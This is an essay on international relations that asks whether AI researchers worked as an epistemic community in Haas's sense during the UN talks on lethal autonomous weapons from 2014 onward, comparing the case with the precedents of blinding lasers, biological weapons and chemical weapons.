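In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem and what would solve it, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Haas thought that they would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group, which may share a goal just as strongly, would not.

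Specialists begin to gain influence when officials face a problem they do not understand, often after a crisis, and cannot tell what is in their country's interest. The officials turn to specialists to explain the causes and the likely results of each policy, and may then see their country's interests differently. If the specialists later get posts in ministries, secretariats and advisory bodies, their influence can outlast the crisis.

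Haas described limits to experts' influence on states. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. The distribution of power among states also restricts what experts can achieve. Leaders may consult them only to justify a policy they have already chosen or to delay a decision.

Nuclear arms control is the standard example of experts influencing what states do. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the idea of nuclear arms control. Leaders had no experience of a nuclear war, so their expectations depended on experts' theories and models. Autonomous weapons looked similar in 2015, because nobody knew what a war between them would be like. But *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which applies the theory of epistemic communities to AI researchers, reports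 doubts that the experts on military AI were coherent enough as a group to play the part nuclear scientists and strategists had played in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

To show influence, a researcher has to identify the experts and their beliefs, trace what they did, find an effect on officials, and rule out other explanations. Haas also recommended comparing times and places where the experts were active with ones where they were not. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most studies had looked only at scientists. Doing so here would be a serious mistake, since only eight of the thirty experts at the 2015 meeting spoke in its technical sessions.

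### Whether the experts formed a community

The researchers who signed the July 2015 open letter fit Haas's description fairly closely, but the specialists the chairs invited to Geneva did not.

| Haas's condition | Researchers who signed the letter | Experts invited to Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Mostly. They did not want their field to build such weapons. | No. Arkin hoped robots would save civilians, and Asaro thought no machine should have authority to kill. |
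| Shared beliefs about causes | Mostly. They expected cheap weapons and an arms race. | No. Scharre feared accidents between opposing systems, and Boothby and Jensen trusted existing law. |
| Shared standards of evidence | On the technology, but not on arms control | No. Engineers asked whether a weapon would work, and lawyers whether it would be legal. |
| Common policy project | A ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | No. They proposed a ban, a moratorium, rules of the road or national weapons reviews. |

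The invited experts agreed about much of the technology. Few disputed that engineers had the main components, or that machines at the time could not judge whether an attack was proportionate. They disagreed about what governments should do, and more engineering knowledge would not have settled that, because a roboticist can test whether a drone recognises a face but cannot similarly test whether a treaty would stop an arms race.

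Windfeld (2025), in *Struggles over epistemic capital*, found a similar division in the academic literature, where legal, technical and military specialists describe autonomous weapons differently and reach different views on regulation. If this is right, inviting more experts would not necessarily have brought governments closer together, because Britain could rely on the lawyers who thought existing law sufficient, while Cuba and Pakistan could rely on Stuart Russell.

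The chairs may have made the disagreement look larger than it was. Mark Gubrud, reporting from the 2015 meeting for The New Atlantis, wrote that every panel has to be balanced and described Paul Scharre as the counterweight to Russell. A chair who needed the cooperation of 90 delegations had good reason to invite both sides. But delegates who saw one speaker from each side could not have known that so many leading AI researchers would support a ban three months later.

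### Who was invited

The chair chose which experts governments heard in the main sessions. After campaigners complained that every expert in 2014 had been a man, ten of the thirty in 2015 were women. This is probably the clearest effect outsiders had on the informal talks, although it concerned who spoke, not what states decided.

The speakers on technology came from a narrow range of countries. The six in the 2016 technology session worked in France, the Netherlands, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. None came from Africa, Latin America or South Asia, or from China, Israel or Russia, whose armed forces had an interest in the subject. Speakers in other sessions came from a somewhat wider range of countries and included Christof Heyns of South Africa, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka and Vadim Kozyulin of Russia.

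Governments were unequally represented too. In *Prohibiting autonomous weapons systems*, Minor (2015) reported complaints that countries of the global South were seriously under-represented among the delegations and statements. The CCW had no programme to pay for their travel, so they were also less likely to bring specialists from their capitals. Minor may have had an interest in stressing this, because the paper was written for Article 36, a member of the campaign, and many supporters of a ban came from the global South. But Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, described much the same problem in a 2018 article for the Carnegie Council. She wrote that many missions had few staff and that many delegates lacked the legal and scientific background to argue forcefully.

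By Haas's reasoning, outside advice should matter most to governments with little expertise of their own, but those governments had the fewest people at the briefings.

The choice of disciplines also had gaps. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* points out that the 2016 panel on ethics had no philosophers. The ethicist Wendell Wallach spoke that year, but in a session on definitions. The chairs could fairly reply that about thirty people cannot represent every country and discipline, and that in 2015 and 2016 they invited both supporters and opponents of a ban.

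### Putting the issue on the agenda

Autonomous weapons were on the UN's agenda before Russell's briefing and the open letter. The CCW's members had agreed in November 2013 to discuss them, seventeen months before he spoke in Geneva. Human Rights Watch had asked for Russell's support in February 2013, so at that stage campaigners were influencing him.

An earlier group of academics has a better claim to have influenced states. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) traces efforts at global regulation to the founding of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and says that Heyns's call for a moratorium helped bring the topic to the CCW. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, agree that the opposition began with academics, but found that the issue gained political traction only after Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012 and 2013. They call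 Human Rights Watch and the ICRC "gatekeepers", organisations whose attention determines whether governments notice a disarmament problem. They also report that governments agreed almost unanimously that the campaign had brought the subject to the UN.

This judgement is more convincing because Frank Sauer belongs to the academics' committee himself and had a reason to give his colleagues more of the credit.

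UN officials helped too. Kane recalled meeting Heyns soon after his report came out and repeatedly raising it with governments, because she wanted the disarmament committee to take up the subject. Her memory may not be exact, since the report she describes was about armed drones, which Heyns also reported on separately. France then used its year as chair to propose the first mandate. It thought a ban was premature, so supporters of a ban had evidently not fully persuaded it.

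AI researchers may still have helped to keep the issue on the agenda. The open letter brought publicity that the campaign could not have gained on its own, and Kane thought it encouraged advocacy organisations. But the number of states raising the issue of the weapons in the First Committee had grown between 2013 and 2014, before the letter was written.

### Changing the vocabulary

The most successful phrase of these years, "meaningful human control", came from the campaign group Article 36. Sauer wrote in 2016 that the group had introduced it at the end of 2013, that governments had since taken it up, and that delegates now repeated their commitment to it almost like a mantra.

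The working definition of an autonomous weapon came from the Pentagon. According to Rosert and Sauer, the talks gradually moved away from philosophical questions about cognition and free will towards a practical definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without human intervention. American policy had used that definition since 2012, and the campaign and the ICRC later adopted it. Russell argued for the same change when he compared a weapon to a chess program. He may have hastened the change by making the existing definition easy to grasp, but he did not originate it.

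The researchers' own words reached some delegations. Pakistan borrowed from the open letter in October 2015, and a Chinese delegate mentioned Stephen Hawking in April 2016, but neither reference appeared in a text that states agreed on. The April 2016 recommendations listed arms races and proliferation to armed groups among the topics for further work. Both were central to Russell's talk, but India had raised arms races and Iraq had raised terrorism in the 2015 debates, so the list could easily have included them without him.

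Outside the UN, the researchers had more success with pictures. Russell recalled that stills from his 2017 film *Slaughterbots* gradually replaced the Terminator in newspaper illustrations. The change may have made the weapons seem less like science fiction to the public.

### Changing the mandate

States agreed to stronger mandates for the talks in November 2015 and again in December 2016. The best argument that the researchers influenced these decisions is that both followed the open letter, which the campaign used in its lobbying. No government is on record as giving a scientist's briefing as its reason for supporting a formal group.

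The chair, Michael Biontino, had a more direct effect. He circulated discussion papers, consulted delegations widely and drafted compromise wording that all could accept. The Review Conference approved the resulting recommendations with minor revisions. Kane concluded that the stronger a recommendation is, the stronger the next mandate will be. She contrasted Germany's activism with the "very conservative approach" of Amandeep Singh Gill of India, who wanted a better diagnosis before anyone examined solutions.

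Haas's method requires asking what would have happened without the experts. The 2014 meeting, held before Russell's briefing and the open letter, led members to agree by consensus to a longer second meeting. The 2016 meeting recommended a formal group although Russell was not among the speakers. The CCW would therefore probably have created the group without his briefing. The briefing may have had a delayed effect, but Russia was the final obstacle, and it attributed its decision not to object to its diplomatic traditions, without mentioning expert advice.

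Once the group existed, scientists had less access to the talks than before. Kane found few AI specialists at the April 2018 session, and those who came were less eminent than in earlier years. The speakers were instead five government officials, on a panel that seemed to her to mirror the five permanent members of the Security Council. The founders of AI and robotics companies had offered governments technical advice in their open letter of August 2017, but as far as Kane knew, nobody had accepted. In Haas's theory, experts gain lasting influence by moving into official bodies, but in this case the outside experts lost much of their place in the discussion after governments created an official body.

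Expert meetings on blinding lasers had gone better. According to Rosert and Sauer, the ICRC convened four between 1989 and 1991, covering technical, medical, psychological and legal questions. The participants backed a ban, and the ICRC took their findings to governments without trying to shame them in public. The United States went from opponent to leading supporter, and the CCW adopted its protocol on blinding lasers in 1995.

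The experts on blinding lasers agreed on a remedy, and everyone already understood what blindness was, but military interests still mattered. The American government insisted that the ban cover only lasers designed to blind permanently, which left it free to use lasers to find ranges and guide munitions. An army would give up far more by renouncing autonomy, which it could add to almost any weapon.

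### Changing national positions

Four states joined the campaign's list of states favouring a ban in 2015, which suggests that the briefing that year did not win over many governments quickly. Ten more joined in 2016. The open letter may have contributed to that increase, but so may another year of lobbying, and the new supporters did not say that AI researchers had persuaded them.

Germany firmly rejected fully autonomous weapons in April 2015, but it had reached that view earlier. The 2013 agreement between its governing parties had called for a ban, as Rosert and Sauer note, though Germany never appeared on the campaign's list of that period. The Netherlands is a better example of expert influence. Two Dutch advisory councils recommended meaningful human control in October 2015, and the government announced it as policy the following April. The government had asked these official advisers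 for guidance, so the Dutch case fits Haas's theory much better than a single talk in Geneva does.

Armed forces had their own reasons to keep people in control. France and Britain saw little military use for fully autonomous weapons, because commanders need to know what their forces are doing. Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2017 that it was not reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life. Governments that said they favoured human control may have been influenced by their generals at least as much as by scientists.

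States also opposed a treaty for reasons that a briefing could do little to change. In March 2026, Liu and Manoj Harjani named geopolitical tensions and factors in the defence industry as the two main reasons why the positions of states in the Geneva group were diverging.

Russell has given dozens of presentations and led a delegation of scientists to the White House. Some officials may have changed their minds without saying so, which could have mattered inside their ministries, but private conversations leave few records. The briefings did not persuade the United States, Russia or Britain to support a ban.

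### Russell's own verdict

Russell came to much the same conclusion, writing in 2022 that the merits of a case have "at best a secondary role" in arms control and that relying on them may even backfire. He had given the talks and interviews himself, so he had reason to rate them more highly. He suspected that they failed because the United States and Britain wanted to keep their military superiority, which fits what their delegations said.

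He also thought it had been a "strategic mistake" to concentrate on robots that attack civilians by accident, because this drew attention away from what he saw as the main danger, the scale on which cheap weapons could kill. Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign had chosen the wrong argument. They wrote that it had reused one that worked against landmines, although better technology might make autonomous weapons better at distinguishing civilians from combatants.

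Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to argue instead that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, an argument that would hold however accurate the machine was. They also suggested a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, in place of a ban on a category of weapons that nobody could define. Russell, by contrast, had appealed to governments' concern for their own security.

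The later draft text in Geneva reflected the idea of a positive duty, since it required human control and left out Russell's concern about mass production. But the argument about accidents may have been necessary at the start. Russell acknowledged that the fear of accidental targeting helped bring about the CCW's first discussion in 2014. An argument about the balance of power would have been harder to fit into a treaty on indiscriminate and needlessly cruel weapons.

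Russell later tried to reach a compromise. In late 2019 Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered banning only small ones by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 was a precedent, having prohibited exploding projectiles below 400 grams. A similar rule would stop swarms of tiny drones that hunt people, but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought this would be better than nothing, but he disliked having to accept in practice that machines may decide whom to kill.

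### What scholars have concluded

Sauer and Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who both published assessments in the autumn of 2016, disagreed about whether a ban was achievable. Sauer thought it was possible because support was growing and no government openly promoted the weapons. He counted the "valuable input" of epistemic communities and civil society among the lessons of the process. Jeangène Vilmer, in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, called a preventive ban "illusory". He argued that civilian research would spread the technology anyway and that powerful states would not give up something so useful. He expected a non-binding document, which he had proposed in a 2014 paper for the French government's policy planning staff.

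Jeangène Vilmer's forecast has held up better so far. The CCW adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019, but as of November 2026 it still had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Even his modest alternative, a code of conduct, proved difficult. It began by allowing attacks only on targets that are military by nature, and negotiators dropped a clause to that effect in September 2026.

Others still see an important role for experts. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew on nuclear history in 2019 to argue that "organized" communities of experts can spur arms control. The specialists in Geneva, however, had no common organisation or programme. Bode et al. (2023) put more weight on political leadership and argued that new law is possible if a state or group of states starts a process outside the CCW. Rosert and Sauer also noted that no state had taken the leading role that Canada played on landmines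 and Norway on cluster munitions.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests that only technical experts can develop ways to verify a treaty on military AI. It gives the example of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but the treaty banned only one, so experts developed a device that inspectors used to tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable tool can show what an AI system will do. Diplomats who doubt that a treaty can be verified are raising a technical question, and researchers could help them answer it instead of only repeating warnings.

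Better instruments may still not be enough. According to an analysis published by Uppsala University (2026), verification requires rivals to trust each other when they feel vulnerable, and that trust has disappeared since the years after the Cold War. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

### The precedent of biological weapons

Russell's favourite precedent is the appeal that American biologists and chemists sent to President Lyndon Johnson in 1966. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons three years later, and an international convention followed in 1972. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* likewise says that pressure from scientists, governments and public health organisations led to the convention.

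The scientists had advantages that AI researchers lacked in Geneva. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who helped organise the appeal, knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and sent him papers on the subject. The president also had a standing committee of scientific advisers. Thousands of sheep had died in Utah in 1968 after the army tested nerve gas nearby, a shock of the kind Haas describes. Nixon could also act alone, whereas the CCW needed every member's consent.

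The 1966 appeal also covered chemical weapons, which make a useful comparison because the same scientists were addressing the same government. Nixon gave up biological weapons completely, but he renounced only the first use of lethal chemical weapons and kept a stockpile for retaliation. His renunciation did not cover the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

Military value explains the difference well. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that states want arms control when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, and that success depends on whether control is feasible. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed them as a deterrent. Generals saw more use for chemical weapons. The scientists probably helped Nixon see that he could safely give up a weapon of little value, but they had less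 success with weapons the armed forces wanted to keep.

Autonomous weapons are closer to the chemical case, and in one respect harder. Fujimoto and Benz point out that private companies develop much of the technology. A government therefore cannot end the work by closing its own laboratories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Manifestos and open letters* (2018) places the company founders' letter of 2017 in a long history of scientists' appeals. The biological precedent suggests that such appeals work best when a government has little to lose by agreeing.

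### Why AI safety gained no mandate

Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who were about as prominent as Russell, briefed diplomats from more than 65 countries in the same year. The weapons talks gained a stronger mandate the following month while AI safety gained none, so the speakers' fame cannot explain the difference.

The weapons issue had a campaign with experienced lobbyists, a government willing to sponsor it, and a treaty whose members met every November and could add a protocol. Delegates could also relate the new problem to rules they already knew, such as the duty to spare civilians. AI safety had no equivalent in 2015. No coalition of non-governmental organisations brought delegations a text month after month, and no UN body had to decide anything about the subject by a fixed date.

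The comparison is imperfect because Bostrom described a more distant danger and spoke at a side event, while Russell addressed the main session of an official meeting. But it is the closest thing to the test Haas recommended, and it suggests that expert advice achieved little at the UN unless a campaign and a sponsoring government had already prepared the way.

The two groups of experts also did little to help each other. *Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that AI governance is still discussed largely in separate communities of experts, one of which deals with military uses. Russell belonged to both groups in 2015, but he mentioned the control of advanced AI only briefly in Geneva, where it was outside the mandate.

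Governments also felt little uncertainty about advanced AI in 2015, because they had no decision to make about it. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and both the Security Council and the General Assembly took up the subject. Bostrom's argument had changed little since 2015, but officials could now use the technology themselves.
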